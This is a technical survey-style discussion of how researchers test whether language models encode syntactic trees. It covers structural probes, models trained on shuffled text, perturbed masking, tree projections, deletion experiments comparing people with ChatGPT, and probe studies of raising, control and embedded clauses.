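| Training text | UD-EWT, nonlinear probe | UD-EWT, linear probe | Penn Treebank, nonlinear probe | Penn Treebank, linear probe | Correct verb form |
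|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.4 | 66.3 | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2% |
| Blocks of four words shuffled | 78.0 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9% |
| Blocks of two words shuffled | 78.2 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 64.7 | 61.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 69.3 | 56.2 | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0% |
| Words drawn at random | 74.2 | 65.7 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4% |

The model in the bottom row has only seen random sequences of words, so it can't have learned English syntax. Yet the nonlinear probe reached a UAS of 80.1 on the Penn Treebank, only 7 points below its score for normal RoBERTa. Some scores vary a good deal between training runs, especially the linear probe's 65.7. The model receives each word and its position as input, and the probe can learn much of the parsing from those. A UAS of 80 from a powerful probe is therefore not evidence that training on text taught the model syntax. Such evidence can only come from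 how much higher the probe scores on the normal model than on a suitably damaged one.

The text with shuffled blocks kept some local order, which may be why the models trained on it lost so little. But all the damaged models did far worse than normal RoBERTa at choosing the verb form, even where their probe results were nearly the same. The gap largely disappeared on another set of agreement sentences, in which other researchers had replaced words at random. There, normal RoBERTa scored 68.7% and the model trained on text with single words shuffled scored 68.1%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's predictions reveal some failures of syntax that trained probes miss.

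Vigneaux and colleagues ran the structural probe on the model that Sinha and colleagues had trained on text whose individual words had been shuffled. Its best UUAS on the Penn Treebank was 9.3%, against 81.5% for BERT-base. They conclude that the probe cannot recover trees from the shuffled model at any depth.

This score is suspiciously low. A tree over $n$ words contains $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, so a random tree recovers $2/n$ of the gold links on average. Penn Treebank sentences have about 21 words without punctuation, which gives a UUAS of roughly 9%. The probe therefore did no better than chance. It did no better on the model's input vectors either, although these contain each word's identity and position, and Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 26.8 from word identity alone. Sinha and colleagues' linear probe reached a UAS of 57.2 on the shuffled model, and UAS is stricter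 because it also requires the correct direction for each link. The probes differ, but a technical fault, such as mismatched vectors and words, seems at least as likely as a real absence of information.

Vigneaux and colleagues also used the shuffled model to check their regression. They found that distance and head variety explained only 19.5% of the variation between relations in that model, and they infer that the effects in the other models do not come from the treebank or from the way they calculate the scores. But if the probe performs at chance, every relation has about the same low score, and there is almost no variation for the regression to explain. The regression would then fail whether the original effects came from the model, the probe or the treebank. A better check would use an untrained network on which the probe still reaches a UUAS of 50 or 60.

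Researchers could use damaged models to compare formalisms by training probes on each formalism. Suppose UD led SUD by 4 points in both normal RoBERTa and the version trained on random words. That lead could not reflect anything RoBERTa had learned about syntax. If the lead disappeared in the damaged version, the probe's preference for shallow trees would be a less likely explanation, although a powerful probe might behave differently on richer vectors. Sinha and colleagues did not make this comparison.

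### A control with matched rival trees

These controls compare a treebank with alternatives such as a chain, random attachments or a model that has seen no word order, but not with a competing syntactic analysis. UD and SUD both systematically describe the same sentences, so hidden states that carry the information for one set of trees will often carry it for the other, and both sets can beat every control. Arps and colleagues' phrase structure trees, for example, passed a comparison with random weights and a test with nonsensical sentences.

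A control that distinguishes between formalisms must use a rival formalism that is as easy to predict as the original in every respect except the one in dispute. SUD is a poor rival to UD because its trees are taller and its dependency links are shorter.

We can isolate the question of whether the determiner or the noun heads a phrase like *the dog* by swapping each determiner with its noun in the UD tree.

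| Word | Head in UD | Head after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| *the* | *dog* | *chased* |
| *dog* | *chased* | first *the* |
| *has* | *chased* | *chased* |
| *chased* | none (root) | none (root) |
| *the* | *cat* | *chased* |
| *cat* | *chased* | second *the* |
| *from* | *room* | third *the* |
| *the* | *room* | *chased* |
| *room* | *chased* | third *the* |

The two trees have the same shape, with different words at some positions. Both have a height of 2, and their 36 tree distances have the same values overall, though not for the same pairs of words. Guessing one constant distance would therefore give the same error for both, so neither tree's height gives it an advantage in the structural probe's training loss. The new tree tests a single disputed decision and is not a complete analysis that anyone would defend, since linguists who treat determiners as heads usually treat prepositions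 as heads too.

Link lengths still need to be matched. When a noun phrase comes before the verb, the noun is closer to the verb than the determiner is. In *the dog has chased the cat*, *dog* is two words from *chased* and the first *the* is three. When the phrase follows the verb, the determiner is closer. A test set with equal numbers of matching phrases before and after the verb would cancel the difference. Auxiliaries allow a similar balance, because the subject in the example is closer to *has*, its head in SUD, while in the question *has the dog chased the cat* it is closer to *chased*, its head in UD.

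Vigneaux and colleagues' regression suggests another mismatch. There are far fewer determiners than nouns, so exchanging one for the other as heads also changes the variety of heads. No choice of sentences removes this difference completely, but one could reduce it by including demonstratives and possessives such as *those* and *her* and restricting the nouns to a small set, then report how the result changes as the variety of nouns grows.

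The overlap between the trees affects the scoring. Let $s$ be the share of links that the two sets of trees have in common. The difference in UUAS between probes trained on them is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{UUAS}} = s\,\Delta_{\mathrm{shared}} + (1-s)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{disputed}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{shared}}$ is the difference in accuracy on the links that both trees contain, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{disputed}}$ is the difference on the links that only one of them contains. For UD and SUD in the example sentence, $s$ is 0.75. If the probes did equally well on the shared links, a gap of 3 points in UUAS would mean a gap of 12 points on the disputed ones. Reporting the two differences separately would show where a lead comes from. If several rivals compete with UD, they should also overlap with it equally, since a rival with more shared links gets more of its score from links that aren't in dispute.

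The design still needs a measure of how much the probe can learn by itself, which a modified version of Hewitt and Liang's random labels can provide. A single coin toss for each noun in the vocabulary decides whether the noun or its determiner is the head in every sentence. The resulting treebank has the same tree shapes, with an arbitrary convention for only the disputed links. A probe that cannot memorise the coin tosses should get only about half of these links right.

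Suppose the probe gets 85% of the disputed links right for UD, 84% for the determiner trees and 50% for the coin-toss trees. Then the probe isn't memorising, and the model's vectors support both analyses equally well. If it got 85% for UD and 60% for the determiner trees, the vectors would support treating nouns as heads, at least for this probe. If it got 85% for all three, the probe could learn any convention of this kind, and its success with UD would not help settle the dispute. Repeating the experiment on an untrained network would show whether a higher score for one analysis depends on what the model has learned.

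*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds a control around a known confound. It uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. Position alone can't explain the probes' lead over this control, which averages 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

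Chen and Chin use a different kind of matched comparison, measuring the distance between corresponding words in different sentence types, such as bare and infinitival clauses. But they only use probes trained on UD, so their comparison cannot show whether another treebank's trees would fit the same hidden states better.

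## Trees extracted without a treebank

All the probes discussed so far were trained on annotated trees, so their output may reflect the annotation as well as the model. Parameter-free methods compute a tree from a language model's vectors or predictions without training on a treebank. If such a method produced UD trees rather than SUD trees, that would therefore be better evidence for UD than a probe's score. But the best-known method produces trees that match UD poorly, and it relies on its own syntactic assumptions.

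### Perturbed masking

BERT learned to predict words replaced in the input by a placeholder called a mask. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this in *Perturbed Masking* to measure how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of each of the others.

Take *It closed on Sunday*. To measure the impact of *on* on *Sunday*, they first mask *Sunday*, run BERT and record the vector it computes at that position. They then mask *on* as well, run BERT again and record the new vector at the same position. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of *on*. If it is large, seeing *on* made a large difference to what BERT expected in place of *Sunday*. In symbols, with $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$ and $s\setminus\{i\}$ for the sentence with word $i$ masked,

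$$f(i,j)=\lVert h_i(s\setminus\{i\})-h_i(s\setminus\{i,j\})\rVert .$$

Repeating this for every pair of words fills a matrix. Here is an invented one.

| Word to predict | Impact of *It* | Impact of *closed* | Impact of *on* | Impact of *Sunday* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *It* | – | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *closed* | 3.0 | – | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| *on* | 0.5 | 3.5 | – | 3.0 |
| *Sunday* | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | – |

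To get a tree from the matrix, Wu and colleagues assume that heads have a large impact on their dependents. They use Jason Eisner's algorithm to find the tree with the largest total impact of heads on dependents, among trees whose links do not cross. The matrix doesn't show which word is the root, so they take the root from the treebank.

With *closed* as the root, *It* attaches to *closed* with an impact of 4.0. Links from *closed* to *on* and from *on* to *Sunday* add 3.5 + 4.5 = 8.0. The UD links, from *closed* to *Sunday* and from *Sunday* to *on*, add 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0, and attaching both words to *closed* adds 5.5. The algorithm chooses the highest total, so it makes the preposition the head of *Sunday*, as SUD does. The tree has a UAS of 50% against UD and 100% against SUD.

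Wu and colleagues report that BERT's real matrix also makes *on* the head of *on Sunday*. They point out that an older annotation scheme also makes *on* the head, and conclude that some of BERT's differences from the gold trees are syntactically valid.

They tested the method on 7,422 short sentences from the Penn Treebank and on the 1,000 English sentences of the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebank (PUD), using UD trees for both. The links in the chain baseline all point the same way. All the methods received the gold root.

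| Method | UAS, short sentences | UAS, PUD | UUAS, PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| Chain | 49.5 | 35.0 | 39.9 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 | – |

The comparison with random weights shows that the trees depend on what BERT learned, but BERT's UAS is only 7 to 9 points above the chain's. Reviewers called the results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that the trees aren't guaranteed to closely match syntax designed by humans, since the method doesn't use any such syntax. They describe the trees as BERT's "natural" syntax and the scores as a lower bound on how well one can parse with BERT without supervision.

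### Where BERT's trees depart from UD

If the trees are BERT's own syntax, their disagreements with UD should follow some pattern that makes grammatical sense. Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, looked for one by repeating the PUD experiment and sorting the disagreements by construction. Of 21,047 words and punctuation marks, 58% had a different head in BERT's tree than in UD. (Punctuation is not to blame. Without it, the counts in the paper's appendix give 59%.)

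| Word | Different head from UD |
|---|---|
| Object of the root | 15% |
| Subject of the root | 24% |
| Object in a relative clause | 78% |
| Subject in a relative clause | 81% |
| Subject in a complement clause | 92% |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 54% |
| Determiner | 54% |
| Preposition or possessive *'s* | 73% |

The root is usually the main verb, and BERT's trees mostly agree with UD about its subject and object. In embedded clauses, they often attach the subject or object to the main verb instead of the embedded verb. In *I don't know why I chose her*, *why* depends on *know* instead of *chose*. They also attach modifiers inside noun phrases to the main verb instead of the noun. In *this will put new limits on*, the adjective *new* depends on *put* instead of *limits*.

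Prepositions are the main exception. BERT's tree for *browse at the morning market* attaches *market* to *at*, as SUD would. Buder-Gröndahl acknowledges that SUD might therefore fit BERT better than UD does, but SUD can't explain most of the disagreements. Prepositions, possessive *'s* and the kinds of noun that usually follow a preposition account for about 29% of them. Even if SUD resolved all these and caused no new ones, about 41% of the words would still have a different head.

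Treating determiners as heads does not justify BERT's tree for *there was a time* either. The tree attaches both *a* and *time* to *was*. If *a* were the head of *a time*, it would attach to *was*, but *time* would attach to *a*. No mainstream theory attaches both words to the verb, just as none treats the subject of an embedded clause as an argument of the main verb.

A bias towards nearby words doesn't explain the disagreements, since the average link is slightly longer in BERT's trees (3.66 words) than in UD (3.52). Buder-Gröndahl's main finding is that words from all over the sentence attach to the root. Based on the appendix, the root has about 8 dependents per sentence in BERT's trees, compared with 5.4 in UD. The algorithm is given the root, but this alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the root of a random tree has only about two dependents.

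Buder-Gröndahl concludes that these trees mostly lack a coherent linguistic interpretation, and asks whether human grammar is the right comparison for BERT. The proposed explanation for the root's attraction is that the main verb carries information about the form and meaning of many other words, so it helps BERT predict them. But a word can help predict another without being its head in any theory. The mismatches may therefore show only that impact on prediction is a poor measure of syntactic dependency, and BERT's hidden states could still encode the clauses correctly. Buder-Gröndahl also acknowledges that the experiment covers only one model, one extraction method and one English treebank.

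### What the extraction method contributes

The assumption that heads have a large impact on their dependents is a claim about syntax, and the opposite assumption is also reasonable. A verb largely determines what kinds of subject and object it can have, but the subject and object also make some verbs much more likely than others. Suppose we use the same invented matrix and the same root, but look for the tree in which dependents have the largest impact on their heads. The links that make *on* the head now add up to 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.5, while the UD links add up to 2.0 + 4.5 = 6.5, so the same measurements now produce the UD tree.

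Eisner's algorithm returns a tree for any input, as the structural probe's spanning-tree step does, so getting a tree from it is not evidence that BERT organises sentences as trees. The algorithm also rules out crossing links. When Wu and colleagues allowed them, BERT's UAS on PUD fell from 41.7 to 33.2, below the chain's score. The higher score is therefore partly due to the ban on crossing links, which suits English because its links rarely cross.

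Wu and colleagues also extracted phrase structure trees. They split each sentence at the point where words on the same side have a large impact on one another and words on opposite sides have little, then split each part in the same way. Niu and colleagues re-examined this method. They changed its input and compared the resulting trees with right-branching trees, which group each word with everything after it, as in [the [dog [has slept]]]. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many phrases two trees share.

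| Comparison | Short sentences | Standard test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's trees with gold trees | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Right-branching trees with gold trees | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Trees from random vectors with gold trees | 51.6 | 29.7 |
| Trees from Roark-Hollingshead distances with gold trees | 67.0 | 50.1 |
| BERT's trees with right-branching trees | 78.6 | 56.1 |

The trees extracted from BERT resemble right-branching trees more than they resemble gold trees. On short sentences, replacing BERT's vectors with random ones lowers the score by only about 6 points, so most of the score comes from the extraction procedure and the shape of English sentences. Niu and colleagues take the random scores as a sign that the algorithm itself contains syntactic information.

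The fourth row shows that low scores are also hard to interpret. Even with the Roark-Hollingshead distances, which contain the whole bracketing, the method scored only 50.1 on the standard test set, so BERT's 42.1 is weak evidence that BERT lacks phrase structure.

### Scoring without choosing a formalism

Even a neutral extraction method would need a standard for judging its trees. Researchers faced this problem well before BERT with unsupervised parsers, which learn to produce trees from text without seeing any annotated trees. Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011) studied three leading unsupervised parsers in *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*. They found that changing a few of a parser's parameters could raise its score considerably. These parameters governed constructions on which linguists disagree, such as whether the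 preposition or the noun is the head. A parser could therefore score badly just because it followed a different convention from the treebank.

They proposed a more tolerant score, neutral edge direction (NED), which counts a word's predicted head as correct if it is the word's parent, child or grandparent in the gold tree. Reversing a single link can make a word's child or grandparent its head. The toy prediction for *The dog slept in the barn*, which had a UAS of 67% against UD, has an NED of 100% because *in* attaches to its UD grandparent, *slept*, and *barn* attaches to its UD child, *in*.

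On PUD, Wu and colleagues report an NED of 69.6 for BERT and 41.2 for the chain. BERT leads the chain by 28 points on NED, compared with 7 on UAS. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT captures dependencies between words without following one human-designed scheme.

But NED also counts some attachments as correct that would be errors under any scheme. In *then the commercial ends*, Buder-Gröndahl reports that BERT's tree attaches *the* to *ends*. In UD, *ends* is the grandparent of *the*, so NED counts the attachment as correct. Attaching determiners and adjectives to the root is one of the most common ways BERT's trees differ from UD, and NED often counts it as correct. Some of the 28-point lead may therefore come from mistakes that NED scores the same way as differences of convention. NED also can't show whether BERT's trees are closer to UD or SUD on prepositions, since it counts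 both analyses as correct.

Another way to avoid a gold standard is to test whether the trees are useful. Wu and colleagues gave different trees to a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative about some aspect of a product or restaurant. The network used the trees to measure how close each word was to that aspect.

| Source of distances | Accuracy, laptop reviews | Accuracy, restaurant reviews |
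|---|---|---|
| BERT's trees | 75.99 | 81.21 |
| Trees from a trained parser | 76.08 | 80.98 |
| Positions in the sentence, no tree | 75.23 | 81.12 |
| Chain | 74.39 | 80.82 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT's trees are as useful as the parser's, or slightly better. Their test needs no gold trees for scoring, but it provides little evidence about which trees are right, because using word positions alone comes within a point of the best result on both sets of reviews. They also added a preference for short links when they extracted BERT's trees for this task.

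### Attention heads and tree projections

Other methods examine the model's internals instead of masking words. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which control how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. These are unrelated to the heads in a dependency tree. Some attention heads link words in ways that resemble particular grammatical relations.

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, compared these patterns with UD and found that they often did not match one to one. Some attention heads covered only part of a UD relation, while others combined several. They changed UD's treatment of a few constructions to fit the attention heads more closely, and built labelled trees by combining heads. They used annotated sentences to decide which heads represent which relation, so their method still needs a small amount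 of treebank data. A researcher who began with SUD might choose different heads and make different changes.

Representational similarity analysis relies on linguistic theory more explicitly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, describes it as comparing a model's representations with prototypes built to embody a particular linguistic hypothesis. The method can test rival hypotheses, but researchers have to supply them.

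The survey also mentions tree projections, a method from Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022). They reason that if a model builds up a sentence phrase by phrase, its vectors for a phrase should depend little on the words outside it. They measure how much the vectors for each stretch of words change when the model can't use the rest of the sentence, then find the tree whose phrases have the vectors that change least. In *the dog has slept*, the vectors for *the dog* should change less than those for *dog has*.

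This method also always returns a tree, but it scores how closely the model's behaviour fits that tree. A low score can be evidence against the assumption that the model works in a tree-like way, which Eisner's algorithm does not test. Murty and colleagues found that transformers trained on three tasks became more tree-like during training, and in some cases produced the same trees as supervised parsers. But the method considers only trees that split every phrase in two. It returns no links between words, so it can't be used to decide between UD and SUD without added rules for identifying each phrase's head.

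### Trees inferred from deleted words

Researchers can also infer trees from behaviour alone, which lets them study people and language models in the same way. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told participants that John has a special way of speaking and says *she had* instead of *She had an idea*. They then asked participants to guess what he would say instead of another sentence, such as *We put some orders together*. The single example fits many rules, such as deleting the last two words or deleting a noun phrase. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the words participants deleted formed a phrase in the treebank's tree.

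The published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Its abstract, quoted in the Language Log blog post *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), reports 372 participants, who spoke Chinese, English or both. The main language model was a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. People and ChatGPT both deleted whole phrases more often than chance would predict.

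But ChatGPT was less consistent than people. In the first experiment, which used newspaper sentences, it deleted a whole phrase 62% of the time in English and 47% in Chinese, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025). Liu and colleagues report that on simpler sentences with the same structure in both languages, people deleted a whole phrase 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, while ChatGPT did so 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese.

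To reconstruct a tree, they paired the same sentence with many different examples and counted which words participants deleted. Suppose that in 1,000 trials with *John found the cat*, participants delete *the cat* 530 times, *found the cat* 440 times and *John found* 30 times. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two as phrases, so it explains 97% of the deletions, while [[John found] [the cat]] explains only 56%. They then searched for the tree that explained the most deletions. For both people and ChatGPT, these trees explained about 80% of the deletions and resembled the treebank's trees more than chance would predict.

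The 80% figure is partly a result of the search, which picked each tree to fit those deletions. Explaining what people delete is a better test, and the trees the search found for ChatGPT did this better than the trees ChatGPT produced when asked to parse the sentences directly.

A commenter on the Language Log post objects that recognising one phrase differs from representing a whole nested tree. Phrases also tend to make sense as units and to recur in similar contexts, so participants could pick out chunks without building a tree. The published supplement gives this some support. In sentences such as *The students look at the complex equation*, participants could delete *at the complex equation* or only *the complex equation*. People and ChatGPT were more likely to leave the preposition behind when it formed a common combination with the verb, as in *look at*. Phrase structure is the same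 whether the combination is common or rare, so it can't explain the difference. But ChatGPT also deleted phrases more often than chance in nonsense sentences such as *The obvious summer lies on the retrieval*, where familiar combinations help less.

These deletions also bear on the choice between UD and SUD, though Liu and colleagues did not use them for this purpose. If a unit is a word together with everything below it in the tree, *the complex equation* is a unit in SUD but not in UD, where *at* also depends on *equation*, so deleting the phrase would count against UD. But if any words connected by links can be a unit, the phrase is a unit in UD too, and deleting it would not favour SUD. The deletions can't show which definition is right.

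A referee complained that the original analysis ignored other accounts of sentence structure. The authors replied that they regard phrase structure and dependencies as the same category for their purposes, in contrast to a plain sequence of words. They replaced "constituency" with "tree-structured" in the title and added measures based on dependencies. They then used a classifier to tell real deletions from random strings of words, using one measure at a time. Whether the deleted words formed a phrase was the most useful measure, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where the dependency measures worked about equally well.

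This result is weaker evidence for phrase structure than it seems, because every example participants saw deleted a phrase from the treebank. The referee asked whether phrases would keep their advantage if the examples showed deletions based on dependencies instead. The authors had already said they would not expect people or ChatGPT to delete a phrase if the example deleted something else. The experiments therefore show that people and ChatGPT can extend a pattern based on phrase structure to new sentences, but not that they would prefer it to a pattern based on UD or SUD.

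## Test sentences and artificial languages that can separate rival trees

Researchers can also test a probe on two sentences in which a pair of words is the same distance apart under the treebank's analysis, but further apart in one sentence under a rival analysis. A probe that recovers only the treebank's trees should return the same distance for both sentences. If it returns a larger distance for the sentence where the rival analysis predicts one, the hidden states may contain structure that the treebank leaves out.

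### Holding one distance fixed

UD and SUD provide a simple example.

| Sentence | Words from *dog* to *chased* | UD distance | SUD distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the dog often chased the cat* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *the dog has chased the cat* | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If a probe trained on UD put *dog* and *chased* further apart in the second sentence, the result would favour SUD. The adverb in the first sentence keeps the words equally far apart in the string, so word distance could not explain the difference. A fair test would also train a probe on SUD and look for a shift where only the UD distance changes, as it does for *dog* and *has* between *the dog has fleas* and *the dog has chased the cat*. (This second pair only works for models such as BERT that use later words.)

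In this design, a shift in distance counts as evidence only if it goes in the direction the rival analysis predicts and nothing else about the sentences predicts the same shift. Probes reproduce their training trees imperfectly, so almost any change of wording can slightly alter the distance between two vectors, and with thousands of test sentences even tiny shifts are statistically significant. Published studies have used the design to compare UD with generative syntax, the family of theories that grew out of Noam Chomsky's work, rather than with SUD.

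### *Seemed to annoy* and *wanted to annoy*

The sentences *They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him* have the same UD tree, in which *they* and *annoy* depend on the main verb, and *to* and *him* depend on *annoy*. Generative theories assign them different trees. In these theories, *seemed* involves raising: *they* has no role in the seeming, so it starts as the subject of *annoy* and moves up into the main clause. *Wanted* involves control, which means that *they* starts in the main clause because it has a role in the wanting, and *annoy* has a silent subject that refers back to it. Many linguists also assume that a control verb takes a larger embedded clause, with an extra layer of structure at the top that separates *they* from every word of that clause.

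In *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, Kennedy (2025) generated 33,120 such sentences from six raising verbs, six control verbs and 61 embedded verbs. Kennedy trained structural probes on Penn Treebank dependency trees, using two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and used the best layer of each model. The verb and object of the embedded clause served as a baseline, since the extra layer of syntactic structure does not come between them.

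| Pair of words | Distance in the dependency tree | Average probe distance, control | Average probe distance, raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| *they* – *annoy* | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| *they* – *to* | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| *they* – *him* | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| *annoy* – *him* (baseline) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The averages leave out the roughly 12% of cases where the probe's tree had the relevant links wrong.

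The assumption that the dependency distances are equal is correct. Universal Dependencies' *Specific constructions*, an older version of the English guidelines, gives raising and control complements the same label and attachment. So the probe responds to a difference that its training trees do not mark.

It is less clear that the extra layer of structure causes this difference. The layer sits above *to*, so it should lengthen the distance between *they* and *to* in every model, but only RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen2.5 model showed a significant effect for that pair. Kennedy finds this puzzling and suggests that *to* behaves differently because it has almost no meaning of its own. This suggests another explanation of the main result. In the raising sentence, *they* has a semantic role only with *annoy*, while in the control sentence it also has one with *want*. If the vectors reflect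 who takes part in which event, *they* could lie closer to *annoy* after *seemed* even if the clauses were the same size. Kennedy accepts that the result may come from the extra role and argues that either explanation involves information connected with syntax. That is reasonable, but a difference in roles would not favour one theory of clause size over another.

Kennedy also describes a companion study of BERT, *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations* (2025). It compares questions such as *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* In all three, *what* is the object of the last verb and is one link from it in UD. The probe's distance between these two words increased from the first question to the third, as did the size of the embedded clause in generative theory. Word distance cannot explain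 this increase, because the second question has the most words between the two. But the three questions also have different main verbs, and the study covers only one family of models.

### Phases and three kinds of embedded clause

Chen and Chin tested 13 newer models with the same three kinds of question. They took their predictions from the Minimalist Program, the current form of Chomsky's theory, and in particular from its idea of a phase.

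In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence from the bottom up, and *what* starts out next to *eat* before it moves to the front. At certain points the grammar closes off a finished part of the structure, called a phase, so that later operations can reach only its outer edge. The phases in English are verb phrases that include the position for the verb's subject and full clauses with a position for a word such as *that*. To reach the front, *what* therefore has to stop at the edge of every phase it leaves.

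In all three questions, *what* must leave the verb phrase of the main clause. On Chen and Chin's analysis, *him eat* contains no further phase, *him to eat* contains one (its verb phrase), and *he ate* contains two (its verb phrase and the full clause). *What* therefore crosses one, two and three phase boundaries, respectively.

They made 1,000 sets of three questions, each with the same embedded subject and verb. The embedded subject was a pronoun or a noun phrase such as *the student*. The main verb came from a different list for each type of clause:

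- **Bare clause:** *see*, *watch*, *make*, *let*
- **Infinitival clause:** *expect*, *want*, *allow*, *need*
- **Finite clause:** *think*, *believe*, *claim*, *say*, *know*, *suppose*, *report*

They trained a structural probe on UD-EWT for every layer of every model, then applied it to the questions without further training. For each pair of words, they estimated how far the average distance in the infinitival and finite questions differed from that in the bare ones:

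$$\beta_{\mathrm{inf}}=\bar d_{\mathrm{inf}}-\bar d_{\mathrm{bare}},\qquad \beta_{\mathrm{fin}}=\bar d_{\mathrm{fin}}-\bar d_{\mathrm{bare}} .$$

The distance between *what* and the embedded subject grew in the finite questions in all 13 models. The typical increase ranged from 0.10 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.50 in Gemma-3-27B. In the infinitival questions, the distance grew less in ten models and stayed nearly the same or shrank slightly in the other three.

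More surprisingly, the distance between the embedded subject and its verb shrank in finite clauses and grew in infinitival ones, in every model and at more than half of each model's layers. Chen and Chin point out that an account on which more structure always means more distance cannot explain the shrinkage. The table gives the median change over the layers where the change was significant, and the results of two further experiments.

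| Model | Finite minus bare | Infinitival minus bare | Infinitival minus finite, both with *expect* | Patching shifts in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.16 | +0.15 | +0.21 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.15 | +0.24 | +0.22 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.21 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.18 | +0.16 | +0.20 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.16 | +0.21 | +0.39 | 4 of 4 |
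| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.14 | +0.28 | +0.19 | 4 of 4 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.16 | +0.31 | +0.33 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.22 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.17 | +0.22 | +0.28 | 2 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.18 | +0.23 | +0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.18 | +0.21 | +0.29 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.19 | +0.10 | +0.27 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.29 | +0.08 | +0.29 | 4 of 4 |

These changes are modest, since the distances in the bare questions were around 2 to 3, but they are consistent across verbs. The finite clause shortened the distance for all 20 embedded verbs in 11 of the models and for at least 18 in the other two.

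Each type of clause has its own main verbs, so the verbs' meanings might have caused the difference. To test this, Chen and Chin used *expect* with both types, comparing *What did she expect him to eat?* with *What did she expect he ate?* The infinitival distance was again larger than the finite one in every model. The comparison with bare clauses was less stable, since with *expect* the finite distance was slightly longer than the bare one in four models. Chen and Chin suggest that *expect* is a less typical verb for a finite clause than *think* or *say*, and *expect he ate* is indeed an unusual phrase.

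### From phases to distances

Phase theory restricts which operations the grammar can perform, but it does not predict how far apart vectors lie in a language model. Chen and Chin acknowledge this and add an assumption, which they call phase-internal cohesion, that words in the same completed phase lie closer together than their distance in the tree would suggest.

With this assumption, the edge of the embedded verb phrase increases the distance between subject and verb in both infinitival and finite clauses. A full finite clause is also a phase and contains both words, which reduces the distance. But the assumption doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so the phase account could also have explained a longer distance in finite clauses. The result therefore fits the account but doesn't test it severely, and Chen and Chin present cohesion as only one possible explanation.

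Chen and Chin's data also contain a second test of generative structure. On their analysis, *him* in *expect him to eat* belongs to the embedded clause, while *him* in *allow him to eat* is the object of *allow*, and *eat* has a silent subject. By reasoning like Kennedy's, *him* and *eat* should therefore be further apart after *allow*. Chen and Chin report the infinitival effect separately for *expect* and for the other three verbs, to show that the two groups could be pooled. The effect was larger for the other verbs in six models, larger for *expect* in five, and equal in two. The probes show no sign of this structural difference, but the test is weak because *expect* is the only verb in its group.

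### The trees the probes were trained on

Chen and Chin's argument that the result goes beyond UD requires the UD distances to be the same in all three questions of each set. They intended the embedded subject to be one link from its verb and two links from *what*. To check, they parsed all 3,000 questions with spaCy, an automatic parser. The subject–verb distance was constant in 98.8% of the sets. The distance between *what* and the subject was constant in 79.4%, and never varied by more than one link.

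But spaCy produces trees in an older scheme related to Stanford Dependencies, not in Universal Dependencies (UD). Chen and Chin state that the two schemes agree on the links that matter here, but UD's guidelines contradict this. The UD page *xcomp*, which covers complements that have no subject of their own, includes the example *We expect them to change their minds*. Both *them* and *change* depend on *expect*, with *them* as its object, and no link connects *them* to *change*.

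Universal Dependencies' *Complex Clauses* deliberately treats the noun phrase as the main verb's object, rather than adopting the "small clause" and "exceptional case marking" analyses common in generative grammar. Chen and Chin based their bare clauses and their clauses with *expect* on those analyses. The guidelines apply the same rule to infinitival clauses, as in *Sue wanted Fred to accept the job*, and bare clauses, as in *Please let us know*. *Him* in *see him eat* therefore depends on *see*. A finite clause has its own subject, so *he* in *think he ate* depends on *ate*.

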